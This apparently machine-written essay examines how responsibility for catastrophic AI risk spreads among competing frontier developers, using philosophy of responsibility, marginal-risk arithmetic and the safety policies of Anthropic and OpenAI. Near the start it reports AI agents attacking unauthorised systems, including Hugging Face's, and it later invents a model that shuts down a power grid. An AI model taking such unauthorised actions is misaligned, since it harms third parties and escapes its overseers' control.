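# Diffusion of responsibility among competing AI developers for catastrophic risk

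## Who could be responsible, and for what

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each party's responsibility because others share in the act or could prevent the harm. Social psychologists use the term for people who do less in an emergency when they know others are present. It also fits frontier developers, the handful of companies competing to train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The leaders of several of these companies say that AI carries catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. Such harm might come from one company's model, but all of that company's rivals would have contributed to its rush to build the model.

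The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The statement says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it does not specify who should do this. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two co-founders of xAI all signed it. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures.

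By 2026 the warnings had become more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Although this is one executive's forecast, it bears on responsibility because people who have publicly warned of a danger cannot later claim they were unaware of it.

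### Five senses of responsibility

In 1968, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the different meanings of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson retells in *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia article. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning it was his duty. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it, though he always held the winter storms responsible. One court found him criminally responsible for negligence, another held him legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart added that he was morally responsible for the deaths. Scholars have since distinguished the word's meanings in different ways. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2010) counts six concepts and uses them to identify common sources of dispute about responsibility,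 while an argument about competing AI developers needs five.

Causing a harm is the least demanding form of responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, a harm has many causes, and a party can be one of them without being the main one. A party can also cause a harm without being to blame for it. In Johnson's example, a driver has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and causes a crash, but nobody would blame her.

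Blame has stricter conditions. According to Porter and colleagues, the party must have caused the harm, had a real choice, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

A duty to prevent harm comes with a role and exists before anything has gone wrong, so a party can hold it without having caused anything. Porter and colleagues add some tests of whether it is fair to assign a duty. One, that the duty should not conflict with the party's other tasks, is directly relevant to a race between developers. Their example is an engineer who is ordered to deliver on time when that means delivering something unsafe.

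Accountability means owing an explanation for one's conduct to somebody entitled to ask for it. Porter and colleagues reserve the word for cases where the party deserves blame, but other philosophers separate accountability from blame, since a good explanation may clear the person who gives it. Liability means owing compensation or a penalty under the law. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation even if it took every precaution, and Johnson thinks such a company may not even be causally connected to the harm. Porter and colleagues always require causation for liability, but their test for a cause is so easy to meet that the disagreement may be small in practice.

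An invented accident shows how the five kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. A frontier developer trains a model and hires an outside firm to test whether it will attack computer networks. In the tests, it sometimes does so unprompted. The testing firm's director wants the next contract and deletes the result, and the developer, with no reason to suspect a gap, releases the model. An electricity company gives the model control of its grid. A regulator has a legal duty to inspect every such system before it goes live, but its inspectors are eight months behind and never reach this one. One night the model shuts down forty substations, and nineteen people who depend on breathing machines at home die. Parliament summons the energy minister, who took office the week before. A statute requires the electricity company to compensate the families, whoever was at fault.

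| Sense | Who bears it most plainly | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused the harm | The developer | It made the model that shut down the grid, though several others are causes too |
| Being to blame | The director of the testing firm | He knew, he had a choice and he hid the result |
| Having a duty to prevent it | The regulator | The law gave it the inspection |
| Having to answer | The minister | Parliament can demand an account from her, although she did nothing wrong |
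| Having to pay | The electricity company | The statute ignores fault |

The model itself belongs only in the first row. Porter and colleagues treat an AI system as something that can cause harm but has no moral or legal duties, so any inquiry must also examine the people and institutions behind it.

If the director had instead reported the result, and the developer had released the model anyway because a rival was about to launch, the developer would share the blame and perhaps carry most of it. The electricity company would still have to pay the families. The views about AI competition differ on questions such as whether the rival's launch lessens the developer's blame at all.

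In practice, responsibility often falls on the person closest to the accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, and she alone carried criminal liability, despite what Porter and colleagues describe as well-documented engineering failures. They call a person in her position a "liability sink".

### The problem of many hands

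The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the wider difficulty in 1980. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he argued that many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions in many different ways, which "makes it difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any official". He rejected the two usual solutions, assigning responsibility by rank and spreading it over the whole group, because he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and acted freely in doing so.

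The problem of many hands, in the broad sense now in use, is the difficulty of holding anyone to account for an outcome to which many people or organisations contributed. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors, gives a stricter definition. Under that definition, the problem arises when one can reasonably hold the group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. A good investigator with access to the records might resolve the broader difficulty, but in a case that meets the stricter definition, the investigator could know everything and still find no individual to hold responsible.

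Thompson returned to the subject in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), this time with large organisations in mind, and advised describing the outcome more exactly. There may be no answer to who is responsible for the environmental harm of the Gulf oil spill, but it may be possible to name who skipped the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. The same approach works for AI. No one is obviously responsible for "loss of human control", but someone obviously is for releasing a model after tests had shown it attacking outside networks, and there is probably a dated, signed record of that decision.

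Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has given everyone a due share of blame, the size of a disaster can exceed the sum of the faults. He proposes appointing overseers in advance, with a defined duty to watch for flaws in how an organisation works, so that people know whom to blame if the overseers fail. He admits that the overseers' need for independence conflicts with their need for inside knowledge. Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, with access like an employee's, would face the same conflict.

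### Felt, claimed and actual diffusion

When people say that responsibility "diffuses" among AI developers, they may mean any of three things.

In felt diffusion, each party feels less responsible because others are involved, as in experiments on bystanders to an emergency. Claimed diffusion is a party's argument, made sincerely or for convenience, that its own share of responsibility is small. A September 2026 article in Down To Earth describes AI companies reasoning that if they slow down "someone else will get there anyway". In a more careful version of the argument, a developer is responsible only for its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds given what all the others are already doing. Actual diffusion occurs when no court, regulator, legislature or board can hold any of the parties to account.

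Any of these can occur without the others. A chief executive may worry about the danger, and write about it publicly, in a country where no authority could penalise the company for a reckless release. A court may order a company to pay for all the damage even though the company argues that its share is tiny. Each also needs different evidence. Psychology and the record of what companies do can show whether developers feel less responsible, and the state of the law shows whether anyone can hold them to account. A claim to a small share has to be judged on its reasoning, which could be good even if the people who make the claim are looking for an excuse.

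### The parties

In late 2026, the companies at or near the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Other American companies, such as Meta, and Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, compete with them. These are the parties whose responsibility is most disputed.

The developers' employees could also be responsible, since the work stops without them. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, and his colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Down To Earth reported. Others have moved towards the companies because of the same belief. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce what he saw as a meaningful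 risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In July, hundreds of AI employees had signed a call for a slowdown. Each employee faces a small version of their employer's problem, because a company can replace a researcher who leaves.

Investors supply the money and expect a return. Outlook India noted in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a possible public offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion in one funding round. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf treats investors' role as central. He describes a few unregulated companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and observes that Amodei, who wants the race to slow, runs the company that is currently winning it.

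Governments can make rules, and the US and Chinese governments hold most of that power over frontier AI. Both governments also want their own side to win. According to Down To Earth, the Trump administration is trying to override US states' rules, arguing that caution could mean losing to China. Other regulators have a narrower reach. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires producers of high-risk systems to assess them before release.

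The last group on the list is people of later generations. They could lose the most, but they cannot sue, vote or summon a minister, and they cannot have caused any of the risk. They are included because others may owe them something, an aspect of responsibility that is often easy to miss when using the five senses of the word. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, recommends asking to whom an agent is responsible as well as for what.

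### Why developers are not bystanders

Frontier developers differ from a passer-by who sees a stranger have a seizure in at least one important respect, which is that they make the systems they warn about. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), says that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...", and on the societies that govern it. His examples include how carefully a company trains a model and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. The comparison with bystanders still partly applies to other companies' models. Anthropic, for example, did not build xAI's systems and cannot switch them off. But even there Anthropic is not simply a bystander, since its own progress is part of what its rivals are hurrying to match.

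Developers are also few, and they watch one another closely. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that when strangers in a crowd fail to act together, each of them may be responsible, but there is no further group to hold responsible because nothing connects them. Frontier developers, by contrast, have many connections. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that the other companies take an interest after a few such messages. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman publicly agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right." These were only statements, and neither man had endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India noted, but the replies show that a signal from one developer reaches the others within days.

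Van de Poel and his co-authors use the term "occasional collection" for a group that has no common aim but whose members can reasonably be expected to organise to avoid a harm. Whether AI developers meet that description depends on what they are free to do, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

Amodei and Karpf agree that commercial competition makes the danger worse. A developer can cite this fact to explain its conduct or to excuse it, which raises the question of whether competition reduces a developer's responsibility or only its willingness to accept responsibility.

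## The view that a developer should count only the risk it adds

According to one view, competition reduces a developer's actual responsibility, because a developer should answer only for the risk it adds. If its rivals would create most of the danger anyway, it may add little risk or even reduce the total.

The view is easiest to accept in cases that don't involve AI. Suppose a truck full of explosives will cross a city tonight, whoever drives it. With the usual driver, the chance of an explosion is one in a hundred. A more careful driver could take the job and reduce the chance to one in a thousand. She would then be putting everyone on the route at some risk, which she wouldn't do if she stayed at home. But an explosion is ten times less likely if she drives, so it would be hard to explain to the people on the route why she should stay at home.

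A developer that worries about catastrophe but builds frontier models anyway can claim to be more careful than its rivals. Whether that is true depends mostly on the rivals.

### The replaceability argument

The replaceability argument holds that an act matters little because someone else would do the same if the agent did not. The philosopher William MacAskill applied this thinking to jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). If one candidate turns down a post, the employer usually hires another, so the effect of taking the post is roughly the difference between the two people. For a company deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system, the argument goes like this:

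1. A developer should judge a choice by comparing what would happen if it went ahead with what would happen if it did not.
2. If it does not build the system, a rival will, and about as soon.
3. The rival would take no more care.
4. So holding back would leave the danger as it was, or make it worse.
5. So the developer does nothing wrong by going ahead.

Steps 2 and 3 are factual claims. Step 1 is a moral claim, and many people reject it because they think taking part in a harm is wrong even if the harm would happen anyway. A developer can make the weaker claim that it makes no difference if it is as careful as its rival, but the stronger claim that it makes things better requires it to be more careful than the rival, and to stay that way when care becomes expensive.

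Joe Carlsmith makes an unusually frank version of the stronger claim in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at a grantmaking organisation, was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic itself could well be the cause. He does not think medical or economic benefits justify anyone building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with current knowledge. The only justifications he finds viable are versions of the replaceability argument, which appeal to "the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways".

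Carlsmith thinks the good Anthropic does probably outweighs its part in speeding up the race, because a company at the frontier can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with some authority. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he gives reasons to distrust that test. The answer depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and the company has absorbed a large share of the people who work on AI safety. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

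One objection is that every developer could reason the same way, and all of them would end up racing. Perhaps each should instead follow the policy it would like everyone to follow. Carlsmith answers that some competitors have declared beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead regardless of what others did. One company's restraint would not lead them to hold back, so the company gains nothing by acting as though it would.

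He thinks Anthropic should be ready to join an enforced agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence until people understand it far better. Until then, it should watch its own marginal risk closely, and there may come a time when it should drop out of the race. His conclusion is narrower than "someone else would do it", because a developer that relies on a rival's behaviour as a reason to continue also has a duty to help change that behaviour.

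### When joining a race lowers the risk

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on its numbers. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careful developer builds the first very powerful system and 30% if its rival does. If the careful developer stays out, the rival will certainly be first, so the risk is 30%. If it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of being first. The total risk is then

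0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%.

Joining has cut the total risk by 3.75 percentage points. A developer that counts only its effect on the total can claim credit for this, even though it is now building something with a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the extra pressure multiplies every risk in the example by 1.2, the total becomes 31.5%, which is worse than if the careful developer had stayed out. The break-even multiplier is 30 ÷ 26.25, or about 1.14. In general, if *c* is the risk when the careful developer is first, *r* the risk when the rival is first and *p* the careful developer's chance of being first, joining helps only when the multiplier is below

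*r* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

The margin is thin unless the careful developer is both likely to win and much safer than its rival.

| Careful developer's chance of being first | Risk if it is first | Risk if the rival is first | Total if nobody hurries | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 15% | 30% | 26.25% | 1.14 |
| 1 in 2 | 15% | 30% | 22.5% | 1.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 15% | 30% | 28.5% | 1.05 |
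| 1 in 4 | 25% | 30% | 28.75% | 1.04 |

A developer with a one-in-ten chance of winning would need to know that its presence adds less than about 5% to everyone's risk, but nobody can measure these quantities to within a few percent.

The example also assumes that the rival would definitely build the system. Suppose instead that the rival might give up or fail, and that the careful developer, having joined the race, would then build the system alone. Even if nobody hurries, joining lowers the total risk only if the rival is more than 80% likely to build the system. At exactly 80%, the risk is 24% whether or not the careful developer joins. Below 80%, joining raises the total risk, because the danger it adds if nobody else would have built the system outweighs the danger it removes if the rival would have. The careful developer can avoid this problem by promising to stop if the rival stops,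 provided it would keep the promise.

The figures above also leave out timing. If the rival working alone would have taken three years longer, staying out would have given safety research and lawmaking three more years. The rival's own level of care may also depend on whether it has competition. If it would have slowed down enough without competition to bring its risk to 25%, then joining raised the risk to 26.25%, even though the developer that joined was the safer of the two.

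### How Anthropic adopted the argument

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy tied each level of capability to safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. This was a standard of absolute risk, so a rival's recklessness did not justify Anthropic accepting more danger from its own models.

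But the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the commitments were therefore always conditional in principle, although many people took the promise to pause as binding.

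Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the condition central. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as lightly revised in April, attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. Anthropic argues that society should care about the combined risk from all AI systems. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

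There were also practical reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds were vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had defined levels of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it concluded that the highest level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

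The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic promises at least to maintain its existing protections against people seeking help to make chemical or biological weapons. These include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls and security measures. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it will grade its own progress. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

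The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, for example, a developer should have a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Three further commitments depend on what rivals do:

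- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate research in this way, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay if necessary.
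- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first two promises fit the arithmetic of the invented example well. A developer with a clear lead cannot say that someone else would do the same thing just as soon, and one whose rivals are all being careful cannot say that they would do it worse. Anthropic has promised the least for the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

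Anthropic defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that its own systems pose relatively lower risks in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company thinks the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on this argument to continue, its policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, and not only from the chief executive. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

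Anthropic (2026) revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and then gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of the changes it lists alters the commitments that depend on competitors.

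### The case for version 3.0, and GovAI's assessment

On the day the rewrite was released, Holden Karnofsky, who led it, published a long personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He also writes that he does not believe any frontier company will significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy.

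Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the old rules discouraged honesty inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work, possibly for years. He says this created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous capability or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. Assessors can more easily report a high risk if the report does not automatically force the company to stop work.

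Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would work as a warning. Anthropic activated its stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either, and thinks that a company that paused during that time would look deluded while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a sound commitment.

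Karnofsky helped write the policy, which blames a collective action problem, but he says he does not think of the race as a coordination problem, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. This matters for responsibility because, if all the developers would prefer to slow down together, each has reason to seek an agreement and keep to it. But if some want to race anyway, an agreement among the rest may fail, and only somebody with power over all the developers can stop the race.

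Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, as it did. They prefer the last option because they had never thought a pause likely. They also value the new reports, especially because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

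Their worries are still serious. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits the danger would not cause the outcry that breaking the promise would have. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. And if the problem is one of collective action, by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

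The incentive that Williams and Freund saw in the old exception also partly remains. A company that wants to continue still benefits from finding that its marginal risk is low, but it now has to state the absolute risk as well, which at least lets others see its reasoning.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI took a different route to a similar place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. These requirements apply whatever other companies do, but with an exception. If another developer produces or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards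 it requires in that area. It has set itself four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has really done this.
2. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

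Fortune (2025) took the revised framework to mean that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Fortune also reported criticism of the clause. However, the clause requires more than a similar release by a rival. A rumour about a competitor's plans would not satisfy the first condition, and the third prevents OpenAI from relaxing its requirements without saying so publicly.

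The second and fourth conditions are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous model is freely available, almost any similar release will seem to add little risk, so the second condition becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. The fourth condition only requires safeguards slightly stronger than those of the least careful company. If that company has almost none, OpenAI could give up most of its own and still be more protective.

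Rivals also affect ordinary decisions under the framework, even when OpenAI does not invoke the special clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models. But when OpenAI chooses which kinds of harm to track, it asks whether people could already cause the harm with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. It says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for this choice. For anyone worried about a race, a baseline fixed in 2021 has the advantage that no rival's later release can raise it.

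| Policy | What has to happen | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer has produced or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, under four conditions |
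| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all rivals with comparable models have strong safeguards | Must delay until its own safeguards are good enough |

OpenAI starts with high requirements and may lower them when a rival behaves badly. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started with lower requirements and promised to raise them when its rivals behave well or fall behind. A company that fails to gather good information about its competitors would therefore stay under the stricter rule with OpenAI's approach and the looser one with Anthropic's. The clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements may not last. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company said it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios.

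### Who checks the comparison

The careful driver's defence depends on what the other driver would have done, and she may be the only person who has looked into that. AI developers are in much the same position. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, staff write the analysis, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether it is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve it, but only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate top-level research and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for readers to judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund say that in the meantime the company is assessing its own work.

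Even an honest assessor would find the comparison difficult. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic can hardly know how good its competitors' safeguards are or how capable their unreleased models are, and he gives this as a reason not to promise a pause that depends on what competitors are doing. But it is an equally good reason to doubt a claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger, since that claim needs the same information. The policy still lets the company make this convenient claim, even though the same uncertainty excuses it from a burdensome promise.

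An outside body with access to several developers could judge added risk better, because it could compare their unreleased models and safeguards directly and check whether a rival assumed to be unstoppable would in fact have gone ahead. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. Such a body might find that each company had estimated its own marginal risk accurately and that the total was still far too high, because small additions from several developers add up.

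## The view that each developer answers in full

According to this view, a developer answers for all the danger it creates, however many competitors it has. A company whose model has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe must justify that full risk, no matter how reckless its rivals are. It might be able to do so, and others may share the blame, but their presence doesn't reduce what the company has to justify. If each developer instead counted only the risk it adds, part of the total risk might be nobody's responsibility.

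Philosophers developed most of the arguments for this view long before frontier AI existed.

### Glover's bandits

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover gives the example of a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but if he turns the job down, someone else will take it.

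Glover was defending consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, so he could not reply that weapons work is wrong in itself. He argued that people who use this excuse often overlook some of the consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, describes what he called a "size illusion". A donor sees that a donation won't make a significant difference to a famine and concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone, although it may save somebody's life.

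Glover's best-known example involves a hundred armed bandits and a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch, each with 100 beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, yet all 10,000 beans are gone. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit's act counts as a fraction of the harm and not as zero, and since each took 100 beans, that fraction equals a whole lunch.

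The principle fits the hurry in an AI race quite well. If one company's early launch leads each of its rivals to cut a few days of testing, nobody may be able to trace an accident to the lost testing, but Glover would still count it. The principle fits the accident less well, because one company's model could do all the damage. Glover separates harms that build up gradually, such as pollution, from outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections, where votes beyond the winning one change nothing. A catastrophe that any of several companies would cause by itself is closer to an election.

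*Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2019), an earlier version of the notes, includes a student's objection that everyone in Los Angeles contributes to the smog but nobody contributes much, so a driver's tiny share doesn't prove the driver did anything wrong. The objection is a good one about smog but less convincing about frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and each one's share of the risk could be large.

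Glover also rejects the popular reply "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. The answer for "telling a lie" differs from the answer for "telling a lie to prevent a murder". A developer could take advantage of this by describing its act as "building dangerous AI more carefully than the company that would otherwise build it", and then wishing that everyone would do the same.

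Glover concedes that a weapons scientist isn't wrong to take a job if taking it really would make no difference, after counting every side effect. He saw that people who believed this would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour, and he considered whether it might be better to keep the idea quiet. AI developers already make the argument in public, so it can no longer be kept quiet.

### Acts that do harm together

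Derek Parfit tried to avoid Glover's concession while still judging acts by their consequences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so if each answers only for the difference he made, neither has harmed anyone. Parfit thinks this is absurd, and concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

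This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the harm, so removing one of them would not prevent it. The man would also have lived if both gunmen and some unconnected stranger had all acted differently, so Parfit needed a way to exclude innocent people from the group that together caused the harm. He counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which includes both gunmen but not the stranger.

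Other consequentialists, including Frank Jackson, have replied that the pair can act wrongly even if neither gunman does. This preserves the intuition that something went wrong, but it doesn't solve the problem of many hands, because no individual member is guilty of the group's wrong.

Parfit's principle is a strong answer to a developer that says its joining the race makes no difference, but a much weaker answer to one that says it makes things better. Neither gunman can claim that fewer people died because he joined in, but the careful developer claims that a catastrophe is less likely because it joined. If the claim is true, the set of acts does less expected harm with the careful developer's act included, and Parfit's reason for calling that act wrong no longer clearly applies.

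### Complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person can be accountable for a harm without making any difference to it. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand planes took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz holds each crew member accountable for what they all did together, because each intentionally took part.

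The argument works well inside a company. A researcher who helps to train a model intends to do her part in building it, so she shares accountability for what the company builds, even if the company could replace her within a week, and even if she might answer for it differently from the chief executive.

Kutz's account is harder to apply between companies. The Dresden crews were carrying out a single plan, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own plan and would like the other's to fail. Kutz treats harms without a common plan, such as pollution, as a more difficult case. But competitors can take part in something together. If two drivers race each other through a town and one of them hits a pedestrian, most people would blame both, even though each was trying to beat the other. The driver who hit nobody is involved because that driver knowingly kept the race going.

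### Ten developers with the same risk

When each developer counts only the risk it adds, much of the total risk can go uncounted. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The probability that all ten avoid it is 0.8^10, or about 10.7%, so the total risk is about 89.3%.

If one of the ten developers leaves, the other nine still create a risk of 86.6%, so each developer adds only 2.7 percentage points. All ten can say this truthfully. But their additions sum to only about 27 points of the 89.3% total, which leaves over 60 points attributed to no one.

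These points have a precise meaning. The probability that exactly one of the ten would cause the catastrophe is

10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 26.8%.

The absence of a single company would have prevented the catastrophe only in those cases. In the remaining 62.4%, two or more companies would each have caused it on their own, so each could say that stopping would not have prevented it. The missing risk is exactly the overdetermined part, as with Parfit's gunmen.

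For the same reason, the developers could lower the total more by acting together than their separate figures suggest. If five of them left at once, the total would fall by 22 points, to 67.2%, while five separate reductions of 2.7 points add up to only about 13.4.

The gap grows with the size of the risks. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.6%, and the amounts that each one adds would sum to 9.1 points. A developer that believes the risks are tiny therefore leaves out little by counting only the risk it adds, but one that talks about a 10% or 20% chance of disaster leaves out a lot.

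The gap also remains if the risks are not independent. Real developers use similar methods, so their models may share flaws. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that all ten systems have a fatal flaw and an 80% chance that none does. Removing any one developer would then leave the risk at 20%, so judging each developer by the difference its removal makes would assign none of the risk to anyone.

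### Splitting the risk equally

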